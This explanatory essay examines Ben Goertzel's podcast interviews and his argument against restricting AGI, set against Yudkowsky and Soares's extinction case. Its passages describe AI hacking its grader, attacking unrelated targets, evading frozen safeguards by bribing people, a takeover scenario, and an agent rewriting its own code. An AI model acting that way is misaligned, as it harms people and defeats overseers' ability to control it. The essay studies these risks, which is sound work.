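# Ben Goertzel's Machine Learning Street Talk interviews and his case against centralizing AI out of fear

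## The interviews, Goertzel's background and his forecast for AGI

Ben Goertzel is an American AI researcher and the founder of SingularityNET, a project to run AI on a network of computers that no single company owns. He wants human-level AI to be built soon and in the open. His opponents, one of whom he has known since the late 1990s, think it could lead to human extinction, and they want the work slowed, stopped or closely controlled. Goertzel replies that acting on this fear would hand the technology to a small elite, or to people who don't care about safety.

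In an interview for Info-Tech Research Group, Goertzel informally defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to generalize roughly as well as people can, making leaps beyond what a system has learned from its teachers and programmers. His stricter, mathematical definition is the ability to achieve arbitrary computable goals in arbitrary computable environments. People do badly by that standard, and Goertzel told Info-Tech that he cannot run a maze in 750 dimensions. He uses "superintelligence" to mean a system whose general intelligence is far above the human level. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values people intend. The systems most people now know as AI, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text.

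### The two episodes

Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) is an interview podcast about AI, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. Tim Scarfe runs it, and Keith Duggar appears regularly. Goertzel's first episode, *#58 Dr. Ben Goertzel*, came out on 11 August 2021 and lasts 2 hours 28 minutes. Yannic Kilcher, who had made his own video about SingularityNET, joined Scarfe and Duggar on the panel.

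Most of that episode is about how to build a general intelligence. Going by the timestamps that Machine Learning Street Talk posted on YouTube, the conversation covers Goertzel's OpenCog software, the graphs it uses to store knowledge, what neural networks lack, and AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximizes reward with unlimited computing power. The discussion of SingularityNET starts at 1:40:08 and lasts about thirteen minutes. The subject comes up again after the wrap-up at 1:53:36, when the panel seems to be talking among themselves. None of the headings mentions alignment, regulation or the risk of extinction.

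In the 2021 episode, Goertzel explains the view of intelligence behind his forecast. According to MLST's summary, he holds that a mind needs the right information-processing architecture, in which several distinct processes (working memory, long-term memory, deliberation, quick reaction) interact. He thinks the search for one "algorithm of general intelligence" wrongly applies physicists' taste to AI. Someone with that view expects AGI to come from putting many parts together, so predicting when computers will be powerful enough is only part of predicting when AGI will arrive.

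The second conversation, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Ben Goertzel on "Superintelligence"* (2024), is much more relevant to the dispute. It came out on 1 October 2024 and lasts 1 hour 37 minutes; MLST does not name the interviewer. It begins with timelines and the limits of LLMs, then covers consciousness, and reaches regulation at 48:50. The references for that part include California's AI bills, a paper by the researcher Sara Hooker on the limits of compute thresholds (legal triggers set by the amount of computation used to train a model), and Gary Marcus's book *Taming Silicon Valley*. Alignment and ethics follow at 59:20 and timelines return at 1:09:15, so regulation and alignment together take up about twenty minutes. The last part deals with Hyperon, Goertzel's current AGI framework, and with transhumanism and a society without scarcity.

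These seem to be his only two appearances in the period. Machine Learning Street Talk's episode lists show only the first from April 2021 to June 2024 and only the second from October 2024 to 2 November 2026. He has argued the same questions at length elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)* (2025) includes a segment on whether alignment is achievable. In 2026 he debated Liron Shapira, a pessimist about AI, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an episode of Shapira's podcast Doom Debates. Shapira pressed him for numbers, so that exchange is the most detailed recent statement of his forecast.

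### Goertzel and Yudkowsky

Goertzel traces his interest in AGI to *The Prometheus Project*, a 1968 book by the physicist Gerald Feinberg that he bought for about a dollar at a used bookstore in New Jersey around 1973. Feinberg predicted machines smarter than people within a few decades and asked who should decide what to do with them, a question Goertzel is still working on. Feinberg's proposal, now dated, was for the United Nations to set up computers around the world so that everyone could vote on it.

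Goertzel studied mathematics because the AI of the 1980s, mostly rule-based expert systems, bored him. His CV (Goertzel, 2021) lists a bachelor's degree from Simon's Rock College in 1985 and a doctorate from Temple University in 1989, with a dissertation on global optimization. When the web arrived in the 1990s, long before there were large AI companies, he became convinced that AI would emerge there, as nodes on machines all over the world that coordinated without a central owner. Decentralization was at first his idea of how AI would work, and he now also argues for it on safety grounds.

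Goertzel's first AI company, Webmind in New York, tried to build AGI alongside commercial products. He was later chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which made the humanoid robot Sophia (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Ben Goertzel*, 2020). By May 2021 he was chief executive of SingularityNET and chairman of the OpenCog Foundation, the AGI Society and the transhumanist organization Humanity+. He has organized an annual research conference on AGI since 2006.

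Journalists often credit Goertzel with coining the term AGI, as in the headline of TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*. The AI entrepreneur Peter Voss recalled in an interview for Intel that he, Goertzel and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, chose the phrase together as the title of a book. Goertzel published that book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, in 2005.

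One of its chapters is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. The two had met through the Extropy mailing list, the main online gathering place for transhumanists in the late 1990s. Goertzel told Shapira that most people there imagined a future run by somewhat upgraded humans. He and Yudkowsky belonged to a minority of perhaps 10% who thought human intelligence was nowhere near the limit that physics allows. Goertzel argues that evolution made the cheetah fast without making it the fastest runner anyone could build, and he sees no reason to think the human brain is the most intelligent system possible.

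In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind to persuade its staff to stop their work, or at least to think hard about safety first. On the same visit, according to Goertzel's *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), Yudkowsky showed off Flare, a programming language he was developing to create AGI himself. Goertzel sees a contradiction in this that has persisted ever since. A kinder reading is that Yudkowsky believed at the time that he knew how to build a benevolent superintelligence and others did not, so he could consistently tell them to stop.

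They nevertheless worked together. Goertzel led research for a time in the 2000s at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute for AI, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the institute sponsored some of his early AGI work. By his own account they tried to reconcile their views, mostly failed, and parted in "friendly, mutually respectful disagreement". In 2010 he wrote a blog post objecting to what he called the institute's "Scary Idea". In the 2025 essay, he replies to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and, as he says himself, reaches largely the same conclusion as he did in 2010.

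### Human-level AI by 2029

On Machine Learning Street Talk in 2024, Goertzel predicted human-level AGI by 2029 and said that superintelligence could follow within a few years. The 2029 date comes from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who told Science Friday that he had forecast it in 1999. Goertzel usually cites the forecast as it appears in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

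Kurzweil reached his forecast by extrapolating the amount of computation a constant dollar buys. According to TWiT's account of an interview with him, that amount has grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is about 56 doublings, or roughly one every eighteen months. If the trend continues, an ordinary computer will have roughly the capacity of a human brain by 2029. Kurzweil then assumed that software would catch up.

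The curve predicts only when the hardware will be ready. Goertzel also claims that the software will arrive on time, and his defense of that claim is partly sociological. He told Shapira that investors put a lot of money into a technology once it has been shown to work, and that Kurzweil's data already reflected this habit. He does not think scale is enough by itself. In his view, "dumb things" stay dumb at any size, and LLMs will be one component of an AGI with other methods at its center. But he thinks those methods already exist in the wider AI field, and that cheap computing lets researchers test and combine them.

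Where he parts from Kurzweil is on the next step. Kurzweil put the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far outstrips that of the whole human species, at 2045, sixteen years after human-level AI. Goertzel thought this much too slow, and told him so at the time, because a human-level AGI could work on itself. In the 2026 debate he broke the process into stages:

- The AGI rewrites its own software. Existing software is so wasteful, in Goertzel's opinion, that this alone should make it ten to a hundred times more efficient on the same machines.
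- Over another year or two it adjusts chip factories to make hardware better suited to AGI, for perhaps another hundredfold.
- At some point it invents a new kind of hardware altogether.

Together, the first two stages would multiply efficiency by a thousand to ten thousand. At one doubling every eighteen months, the historical trend would take fifteen to twenty years to produce the same gain, which would put it close to 2045, Kurzweil's date. Much of the difference between the two men's forecasts therefore depends on whether a machine can make that gain in two or three years. Goertzel's multipliers are an experienced programmer's guesses, and he offers no measurements to support them. It's also unclear how much a thousandfold gain in efficiency would increase intelligence.

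In 2026 he gave much the same dates as before. He thought human-level AGI might come in 2027 or slip to 2032, and still considered 2029 a good estimate. A "significantly superhuman" system would follow within six to twelve months, and something far beyond that one or two years later. He would have said a week instead of months, but he expects a sensible AGI to be cautious about modifying itself, as a person would be about taking a soldering iron to their own brain.

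Goertzel's forecast has changed little since 2023. In July of that year, he said in SuperDataScience's *The (Short) Path to Artificial General Intelligence, with Dr. Ben Goertzel* (2023) that he expected AGI in three to seven years. Koetsier's *AGI in 3 to 8 years* gave his forecast as three to eight years before a conference he held in Panama in 2024.

His earlier record is more awkward. Around 2007 he was giving talks called "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". When Shapira suggested that this had put him a decade early, Goertzel pointed to the second half of the title. He said the people who controlled the money did not try until ChatGPT startled them into it, and that companies worth trillions of dollars and several governments are now trying hard. Shapira conceded the point about effort. It's a fair point, but it also means that nothing that happened by 2017 could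 have counted against the forecast. The money that eventually came also went overwhelmingly into LLMs, so the present boom does not show that Goertzel's own designs would have worked in ten years with proper funding.

### Who else expects it this soon

Kurzweil recalls that experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 put human-level AI a hundred years off. By late 2026 Goertzel's date looks unremarkable and may even be on the late side. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, goes further. Its authors all now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial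 deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

These forecasts predict different milestones. Goertzel's AGI generalizes about as well as a person. Kurzweil, in TWiT's account, requires a system that can match an expert in every field at once, and the AI Futures Project's first milestone concerns a single profession. A system might reach one of these years before another. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Goertzel's own organization, the AGI Society, responded in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which noted that neither man had specified a definition or a test. It cited Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the rules and goals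 of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC-AGI-3 is among the usual benchmarks closest to Goertzel's informal definition, and results like these make a forecast of 2029 easier to defend than it was in 2024.

The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading laboratory. If the estimate is right, it supports Goertzel's argument about self-improvement. It fits less well with his views on architecture, since the systems speeding up the research are built around LLMs.

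Its forecasters draw a very different conclusion from the dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's founder and a former OpenAI employee, was already arguing in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AGI could come by 2029. The short timeline alarms him because a race between the United States and China could leave too little time to solve alignment and end in an AI takeover. Goertzel worries about that race too. He told Shapira that rival American and Chinese systems, each upgrading itself to outdo the other, would "probably not be good". But he also believes that humanity may well destroy itself by other means without beneficial AGI, so he thinks a late arrival is dangerous too.

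Shapira, who accepts both the 2029 date and the rapid progress afterwards, divides the case for doom into whether a superintelligence could kill everyone and whether it would. He and Goertzel agreed that it could. Goertzel said that even an AI less capable than people could do it if it had buggy code and a connection to the world's weapons.

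## Whether a superintelligence would be hostile by default

### The argument for extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument starts from how developers make modern AI. A neural network holds billions of numbers, called weights. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly after each answer, depending on whether they made the correct answer more or less likely. After billions of repetitions, the answers become intelligent. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* compares this to growing a plant, which takes water, soil and sunlight but no knowledge of DNA. Nobody writes the resulting program, and according to a briefing by MIRI (2024), Yudkowsky's institute, engineers can't explain why a modern AI makes a given choice.

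On this view, training rewards a system for behaving well but does not determine what it ends up wanting. *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, defines wanting as steering reliably toward some outcome and adapting when obstacles appear, which need not involve feelings. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave an example from evolution. Natural selection favored people who ate what kept them alive, and an observer of early humans would have thought their diet was going well, with only their liking for honeycomb as a sign of trouble. Once people were clever enough to produce all the tasty food they liked, they made themselves ill with it. An AI could likewise behave well until it became capable enough to have other options. This makes the argument hard to test, because both sides expect weaker systems to behave well most of the time.

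MIRI argues that a superintelligence could be dangerous to people without hating them. MIRI regards solving problems over a long period as essentially the same thing as pursuing goals, so it expects any superintelligence to have goals. *The problem* (2025), an introduction to the institute's views, holds that most possible goals would be very bad for people, since most states of the world that a superintelligence might aim for are incompatible with human life. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Resources for Chapter 5* that it wouldn't keep people around for their usefulness either, because humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments step in aggressively and soon.

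The book's claim applies only to a superintelligence made with anything like current techniques, a condition its title leaves out. Goertzel's essay accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of "treating beneficial AGI as impossible", and a reader corrected him on this point in the comments. Goertzel also thinks LLMs are a poor basis for a benevolent AGI. He told Shapira that an AGI needs motivations at its core, and that "a shallow agentic wrapper around a next token predictor" won't do. The two sides therefore disagree less about the systems the big companies are now building than their titles suggest. They disagree about whether a different design would escape the problem. It's not obvious that Goertzel's designs are different enough, since OmegaClaw, his experimental agent, gets much of its ability from a standard LLM.

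### From "might" to "almost certainly"

Goertzel's oldest complaint is that the pessimists slide from a possibility to a near-certainty. In his 2010 post, which IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, republished, he defined the "Scary Idea" as the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He had not found the argument for it laid out anywhere, so he reconstructed it from four premises:

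- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI whose values are only roughly human would soon drift away from them.
- Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it will probably improve itself very fast (a "hard takeoff"), and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- Unless the AGI is provably friendly at the start, a hard takeoff will probably produce something that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

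Goertzel accepted that the conclusion follows from the premises. He found the claim about random minds fairly plausible but doubted the rest. He argued that human values are probably robust because they have changed throughout history and taken many forms. But all those changes took place in human brains, so they are little evidence of what would happen to roughly human values in a machine.

In 2010 Goertzel called a hard takeoff possible but would not estimate its odds. He now expects a human-level AGI to become significantly superhuman within a year, which is close to what the pessimists were saying. He has therefore given up some of his earlier reasons for doubt, and his dispute with them now depends more on what the AGI would value.

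He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about an idealized computer depends on physics that scientists may revise, and nobody knows how to turn "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. Goertzel had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to run. He proposed instead to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. People would then know more when deciding what to do next, and he allowed that they might choose to pause.

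The complaint about a missing argument was fair in 2010. It is less fair to the book, which argues that the way training works gives reason to expect bad goals. That reason may not justify a claim of near-certainty. *More Was Possible*, Collier's review of the book, identifies premises that Yudkowsky and Soares did not fully explain. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the book offers vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. They have a stake in the matter, since by their own account their critics say their work will destroy the world, but their criticism has some force. The story about sweet food is a single case, and natural selection could not inspect a brain or retrain it after noticing a problem, whereas developers can try to do both, if imperfectly.

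The pessimists are right, however, that not knowing what a superintelligence would want doesn't make a good outcome as likely as a bad one. Anyone who expects it to leave room for people still needs a reason, and Goertzel offers several.

### Possible minds and likely minds

Goertzel first argues that nobody is going to pick a mind at random. *Orthogonality thesis*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes the space of possible minds as enormous, with all of humanity in a tiny corner of it, and argues that the space contains a mind for almost any goal. He says people will instead build "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. He told Shapira that worrying about random minds is like worrying that a random child won't love him, when he raised his own children in a particular way.

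This is a good answer to an argument that only counts possible minds. But Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the training method that if training reliably produces goals the developers did not intend, the developers' good intentions won't narrow down the result very much. Goertzel needs to show that his way of making a mind would transfer human values to it, and pointing out that its makers are human doesn't establish that.

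Goertzel next criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* describes this as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, and compares it to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. In the debate, Goertzel called the thesis "a very dishonest and misleading idea", though he also thought it was probably true. He objected that a combination can be possible in principle and still hardly ever occur. He said a mind's goals are interwoven with the rest of its workings, so what matters is which combinations are likely in a system that people could really build.

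Shapira split the question into three: whether an AI with extreme intelligence and awful values is possible, whether many such AIs are possible, and whether we will build one. Goertzel said yes to the first, wasn't sure about the second, and thought only the third mattered. Shapira agreed that only the third mattered. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers Goertzel independent support. It argues that people defend the modest claim that such an AI is possible and then treat it as showing that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, which makes hostile AI look likelier than the argument warrants.

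Yudkowsky and Soares avoid that mistake in *Orthogonality*, another part of their supplement, where they say outright that the thesis shows nothing about how easy it is to give an AI one goal or another. They use it only to answer the intuition that a superintelligence would find a pointless goal too stupid to pursue. Several critics cited in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) still defend that intuition. They think that reducing happiness to a count of smiling faces, or maximizing paperclips, can hardly be a sign of superintelligence.

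The book's reply is a thought experiment about tiny titanium cubes. A person who had to sell such cubes to feed a family would work out how to make them efficiently and wouldn't stop because cubes are boring. So a mind can know how to make cubes, and another mind could have that knowledge connected directly to its actions. That second mind might get top marks on a written ethics exam and still make cubes. This seems right as far as it goes. It also weakens Goertzel's argument that teaching values looks feasible because developers can already influence the behavior of LLMs through training. A model that gives ethical answers has learned what people consider ethical, but the dispute is about whether it would act on that knowledge when it had better options.

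### Compassionate animals and well-raised children

Goertzel has some evidence that intelligence and kindness go together in practice. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms, and also emotionally warmer. Humans, who are more intelligent still, can sympathize with creatures quite unlike themselves. The psychologist Alison Gopnik similarly says, in an interview Belshaw quotes in *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence*, that more intelligent animals have more social bonds and cooperate more.

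Gopnik's explanation, however, makes the pattern less useful to Goertzel. She connects it with large brains, long childhoods and the number of adults who help with the young. Those are facts about how certain animals live, and a machine could become very intelligent without any of them. Yudkowsky and Soares can also accept the pattern. In *Orthogonality*, a bird discussing aliens thinks love and friendship might arise in quite a few evolved species, but she is less hopeful about machines because the process that creates them is so different.

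Goertzel proposes deliberately giving an AGI something like a childhood. He told Shapira that bringing up a child to be warm and compassionate is "not that hard", and that his three adult children are pretty nice people. Shapira objected that it's hard to tell how much of their compassion was built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity is inborn but said that a loving upbringing brings it out. An AGI would therefore need an architecture that tries to understand itself and others, compassion among its top-level goals, and experience of doing useful work alongside people. He considers this a major engineering achievement, but no harder than building a bridge or a laptop.

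That answer gives up most of what made the analogy reassuring. The hard part of Goertzel's plan is designing the AGI's mind, and parents don't have to design their child's brain. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety*, a series on the Alignment Forum, calls it a mistake to think that raising an AGI in a loving human family is all that safety requires. It treats the innate part as a research problem, which is to find out how the human brain produces social instincts and then try to build them into a machine. Someone who shares Goertzel's hopes could pursue that research, but it is unfinished.

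There is more support for starting early. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) argues that developers should instill human values from the beginning of training rather than correct a finished model. It describes first attempts, in which human feedback shapes the initial training, as encouraging. Its position is close to Goertzel's, although the paper concerns the kind of model he thinks is unsuitable.

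Goertzel and Shapira picture a superintelligence differently. Shapira expects AI to get rapidly better at bringing about whatever outcome it aims for, and since everyone lives in the same world, one agent's success can rule out another's. Goertzel called this "a very childish and irrelevant way to look at the universe". He granted that a superintelligence would be extremely good at achieving goals, but doubted that it would care much about doing so. He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at all their playground games, but that this hardly sums up his life. The comparison is flawed because he loves his daughter. A stronger player who felt nothing for the children could still build over their playground, even without caring about winning their games.

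### Whether good goals would last

If someone builds a compassionate AGI, Goertzel expects it to rewrite its own software, so its compassion would have to survive each rewrite. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) rejects the usual safeguards. If developers freeze part of the code, an AGI may use the rest to get around the frozen part, or persuade or bribe someone to change it. Setting one AI to guard another helps only if the guard has good motives.

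He proposes giving the system a metagoal, which is a goal about its own goals. Write G(t) for the goals at time t, d for a measure of how far apart two sets of goals are, and N for a fixed interval. The system should then try to ensure that

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N)), where c is less than 1.

Each change in the AI's goals must be smaller than the one before by a fixed factor, c. If c is one half and the first change has size 1, the next ones must be smaller than 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The goals can then never end up more than 2 away from where they started. In practice, random disturbances would keep the changes from shrinking to zero, so Goertzel expects a small, steady "tremor" in the goals.

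Goertzel uses the contraction mapping theorem to argue that the whole system settles into a stable state. The theorem applies to any process that brings every pair of starting points closer together by a fixed factor, and it guarantees that repeating the process leads to the same point from any start. He says he is sketching an argument, not proving it, and lists seven ways it could fail. For instance, the metagoal might be too weak, or later modifications might gradually bypass it.

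One of the seven, that a system might have several stable sets of goals, deserves more weight than he gives it. The metagoal only makes a single system's changes smaller over time. The theorem requires two systems with different goals to become more alike, and the metagoal doesn't ensure that. A malicious AGI whose goals changed less and less would satisfy the metagoal and stay malicious. At best, then, the method preserves the goals the builders put in, and the pessimists doubt that anyone can put in good ones.

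Goertzel told Shapira that he has tried to convince himself that an AGI with nasty values would probably become kind as it grew more intelligent, and hasn't managed it. He is more confident about an AGI that starts out kind. After further work in 2025, he is satisfied that above some threshold of intelligence, a beneficial system would very probably stay beneficial. His argument is roughly that a capable enough system can simulate a proposed change to itself and the effects on the world, then reject the change if it would damage its goals.

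He cannot prove this for a system that is only just at human level, because it has too little capacity to model itself. No one has a formal model of the human world that such a proof could use, either. Shapira agreed that goals would eventually become stable, but worried that an early version might stabilize on something horrible. The pessimists also have no proof. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), proposals in the tradition of Soares and his colleague Fallenstein for AI that accepts correction have the same gap, because they specify a safe property without showing that it survives self-modification.

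Some invented numbers illustrate why the early stage matters so much. If an AGI rewrites itself 100 times, with an independent 1% chance of losing its goal each time, its chance of keeping the goal is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With a 0.01% risk per rewrite, the chance is about 99%. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves with every rewrite, as it might if the system kept getting better at checking its own changes, the chance is about 98%, and nearly all the danger comes from the first few rewrites. But if the risk starts at 30% and halves each time, the chance is only about one in two. Goertzel's result gives some reason to expect the risk to fall, but it doesn't establish how high the risk is at the start.

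Goertzel's practical evidence on self-modification comes from OmegaClaw, which can rewrite its code while it talks to a user. He told Shapira that it tries to be helpful but sometimes completely misunderstands and does "the wrong dumb thing". It has occasionally changed its own code and disabled itself, so his team had it make a clone and try out modifications there first. These failures are accidents of a system too weak to be dangerous, not signs of hostility. The fix supports his view that developers learn safety by building things and repairing what breaks, but it would be less reassuring with a system that could do serious harm on its first mistake. When he described these failures, OmegaClaw lacked the compassionate goal system he planned to add by the end of the summer, so they don't test his main proposal.

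### Goertzel's probability of doom

When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, Goertzel answered "π percent", because pi is a nice number. He thinks there is no rational way to estimate it. Asked about the view that the risk is below 0.01%, he said it might be reasonable but seemed optimistic about geopolitics. He doesn't fully trust the people who control nuclear weapons, and he thinks worse weapons may follow even without AGI. He also wouldn't say whether civilization has at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and added that an answer wouldn't change anything he does.

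Goertzel's argument needs a rough comparison of risks, even if it's reasonable to distrust precise figures here, including MIRI's 90%. As Shapira told him, even a dangerous AGI might be worth the gamble if humanity had an 80% chance of destroying itself anyway, while a 10% chance would be a reason for more caution. Goertzel ends his 2010 post by saying that holding back a beneficial AGI over speculative fears amounts to killing his grandmother, since it could cure the diseases of old age. The harm from delay is real, but how much risk it justifies depends on the odds he declines to give.

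## Regulation, pauses and who ends up in control

Goertzel could be wrong about how a superintelligence would behave and still be right that restricting AI would make matters worse. In his 2025 essay, he argues that fear of extinction will lead to restrictions. Development may then go underground, "into the hands of the least scrupulous actors", or the big companies will bend the rules to suit themselves (regulatory capture) and a small elite will end up in control. He thinks either outcome would be far more dangerous than letting very large numbers of people build AGI in the open.

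For the argument to work, several things have to be true:

- Fear has to produce real restrictions. Speeches and voluntary promises aren't enough.
- For work to go underground, someone has to be able to build AGI without the authorities noticing. The less computing power AGI takes, the easier this is.
- For an elite to take control, the rules have to burden newcomers more than the leading companies. Expensive licenses would do that. A limit on only the most capable models would do the opposite, at least at first.
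- Open development has to be what would happen otherwise.

Goertzel says least about the last condition. Without restrictions, the current race between a few very rich companies and two governments would continue in the near term, and he dislikes that too. Unless open projects can compete with those companies and governments, the only choice is whether to restrict that race.

The two bad outcomes Goertzel describes also need opposite circumstances. If small groups can easily evade the rules, no elite gets sole control, and if the rules stop them, little AI development goes underground. He presents the outcomes as alternatives, so he isn't contradicting himself, but evidence for one is usually evidence against the other.

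### Compute thresholds

Regulation takes up ten and a half minutes of the 2024 interview, but Machine Learning Street Talk's notes for that part list only references, not what Goertzel said about them. The California reference, at 50:50, is to a package of bills by State Senator Steve Padilla, not to SB 1047, the better-known safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed two days before the episode came out. Padilla's bills concerned a public AI research hub and standards for AI services bought by the state, so they had little to do with extinction. The list also includes Gary Marcus, who calls for much tighter regulation of the big AI companies in *Taming Silicon Valley*, and Sara Hooker, who criticizes a regulatory tool that many proposals for a pause rely on.

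A compute threshold gives a developer extra duties, such as reporting to the government, when training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, discusses the two best-known examples, 10^26 operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order and 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, enacted later that year, also uses 10^26. According to Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, SB 1047 would have required data centers to verify the identity of any customer who used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill.

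Regulators like the measure because it is a single number that outsiders can check, often before the model is finished. Hooker objects that it is a poor guide to risk. Better data, further training on examples of good answers, and more computation when the model is in use can all make a model more capable without much more training compute. She notes that no policy includes a justification for its choice of number, and that no model in use when she wrote had reached 10^26 operations. The rules also don't specify which operations count, which makes them easy to game. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes two ways around the rules. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, or adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for its initial training.

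One of Hooker's examples is Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. The comparison somewhat overstates her point, because weights are not the same as compute. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama, which gives

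Falcon 180B: 6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24

Llama-3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23

So the better model had less than a twentieth of the weights but used about a fifth of the compute. That gap in compute is still large, and it supports Hooker's argument.

Anthropic has since published information that provides a better test of compute thresholds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes the later stages of training, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A 10^26 threshold applied model by model would therefore have missed most of the year's releases from one of the strongest developers. A commenter on the same post pointed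 out that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded it. Kaplan also did not claim that the models under 10^26 were below the European threshold of 10^25.

A year earlier, the worry had been that thresholds would cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 and 165 would exceed 10^25, enough to strain regulators. A fixed threshold may cover many mediocre models that took a lot of compute and at the same time miss excellent ones that took less.

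Defenders of thresholds never claimed that they were enough on their own. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call them one tool among many, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends updating the numbers or replacing the metric as the technology changes. Hooker herself suggests adjusting the threshold each year to cover a fixed top percentile of new models and combining it with an index of several measures of risk.

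Lowering the number, however, is awkward for anyone who wants a pause. If frontier models need less compute, inspectors have to watch smaller data centers, of which there are many more. According to the LessWrong post, this was very bad news for international agreements that depend on checking compute. It is also better evidence for Goertzel's fear of underground development than anything in his own essay. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a large laboratory would be hard to hide even if a single training run were not.

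### The case for stopping or slowing

Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt that applies to everyone. Their book proposes an international treaty to monitor concentrations of advanced AI chips above a limit that might be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. The treaty would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI methods. If a country built a forbidden data center and ignored warnings, the others would have to be willing to destroy it, with military force as a last resort.

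Their strongest reply to Goertzel is that nobody could control a superintelligence, so an elite that built one would die with everyone else. If they are right, keeping AGI away from the wrong people matters much less than keeping anyone from building it. A treaty that stopped all developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratories, would not give any of them control of AGI.

It would concentrate power of another kind, though. A limit of eight chips would apply to ordinary university groups and small companies, and enforcing it would take inspectors with very wide powers. The ban on research would directly affect Goertzel's work. He told Shapira that a rational, benevolent world government setting the pace of AGI was a "pleasant idea to science fictionally speculate about". A treaty wouldn't strictly need a world government, since rival states have limited nuclear weapons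 without one, but missiles and warheads are easier to find than eight chips.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something milder in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026. He called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, without halting training or technical progress. His first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

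His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers now have something to study, and he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a better argument for slowing down than an appeal to caution alone, because Amodei explains how the time would be used. It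 also partly resembles Goertzel's 2010 view that people should build early AGIs, study them and then decide how to proceed.

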